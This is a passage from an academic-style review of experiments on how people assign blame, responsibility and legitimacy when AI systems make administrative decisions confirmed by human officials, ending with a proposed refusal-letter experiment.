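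Participants who had only one action available could still decline it, but declining would not have solved the emergency, and they did so in only about 3% of decisions. An officer who has the final say but finds it hard to disagree with the software is in a similar position, and she may feel little responsibility for a refusal issued in her name.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But none of the actions would have prevented the final crash, so even people with six options had no real control over it. They felt responsible because they appeared to have a choice. This supports the researchers' warning that designers might be tempted to give overseers choices that make no difference.

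It is less clear whether people who felt less responsible put more responsibility on the AI system. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six (p < .02). Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. No outsiders judged the participants, so the experiment can't show whether the public would have excused those with one option.

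### Who answers for a welfare decision

Research on public offices is closer to the claimant's case, though it offers less evidence about the reviewer's control. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* reports a vignette experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens judged administrative errors. They blamed the government authorities less when the error came from an AI system, or from a human using AI assistance, than when it came from a human deciding alone. This result covers only blame on the authorities, so it doesn't show how much blame an individual official would get.

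Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, tested whether perceived legitimacy depends on who must answer for a decision. The 978 participants in China imagined waiting for a welfare payment, with the amount calculated by an AI system and confirmed by staff at the social security bureau. The party that had to answer for the decision was the AI system, the company's developers or the officials who operate the system. A supervisory group of political leaders, experts or citizens could hold that party to account. Each participant read three versions and rated fairness, acceptance of the decision and trust on seven-point scales. The researchers treated these as three parts of perceived legitimacy.

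Officials scored highest on all three measures. The main text gives detailed estimates only for trust. Making humans answerable instead of the AI system raised trust by 0.10 points, and officials scored 0.30 points above developers. Both effects are small (0.03 and 0.15 standard deviations). Trust was also slightly higher, by 0.12 points, when citizens supervised than when political leaders did.

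This experiment is the most direct evidence that a decision seems more legitimate when an official has to answer for it. Staff confirm the payment in every version, so the experiment changes who answers for the decision without changing the described review. But participants may have imagined a more careful review when staff had to answer for it, in which case the imagined care would explain part of the effect.

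Of the 1,672 people who started, the researchers excluded 578 who couldn't correctly say who answered for the decision and who supervised. If some versions were harder to remember than others, the people left in each group may have differed in ways that affected the results. Many people reading an official letter would presumably miss the same details.

Nothing went wrong in the scenario and the payment was on its way, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect larger effects after a failure. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* gives some support for this. In its three survey experiments on 1,135 people in China, accountability mattered most for legitimacy when an AI decision brought citizens a loss. When the outcome was good, how well the system worked mattered more. A refused claimant might therefore care more about who answers for the decision than the participants awaiting a payment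 did. Neither project told people how much power the accountable party had over the decision, so we can't tell whether they would value a powerless official's accountability less.

### From blame to legitimacy

Only those last two projects measured legitimacy. The car and drone experiments measured blame, causation or responsibility, and the study of administrative errors measured blame on the authorities. Even if people blamed reviewers regardless of how much control they had, that would not show that a reviewer's signature makes a decision legitimate. Such blame would be consistent with a signature effect, because a powerless officer could still be the person who answers for the refusal. But people can also blame an officer because they think her decision was illegitimate. The patients suing Cigna, for example, complained about the doctors' sign-offs.

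Blame and accountability also differ in timing. Accountability means that someone must explain a decision and may face consequences for it, which can reassure people before anything has gone wrong, while blame comes afterwards. A claimant might welcome an officer's name because she can phone the officer and ask for reasons, without thinking that the officer is at fault. She might lose interest in the name once the officer tells her that the software decides.

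The driving results may not carry over to offices for other reasons. When a car kills a pedestrian, something has obviously gone wrong, but a claimant often can't tell whether a refusal is a mistake. If the refusal is correct, there may be nothing to blame anyone for, but the office still needs her to accept it. Participants in the car experiments also judged a stranger's accident, whereas a claimant judges her own case. The human in those experiments was usually a private driver, while a housing officer works for the organisation that benefits from the refusal, so a claimant may hold the office responsible whoever signs it.

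An experiment could test whether having someone to blame makes a refusal seem more legitimate. It would use four versions of the same refusal letter, varying whether the letter names an officer or only the office, and whether officers are described as able to change the software's result. Participants would rate how responsible an officer is for the refusal and whether the office had the right to refuse. If naming an officer adds legitimacy by giving people someone to hold to account, it should raise both ratings, even when officers can't change the result. If it raises only the responsibility rating, it has given people someone to blame without making the refusal seem more legitimate.
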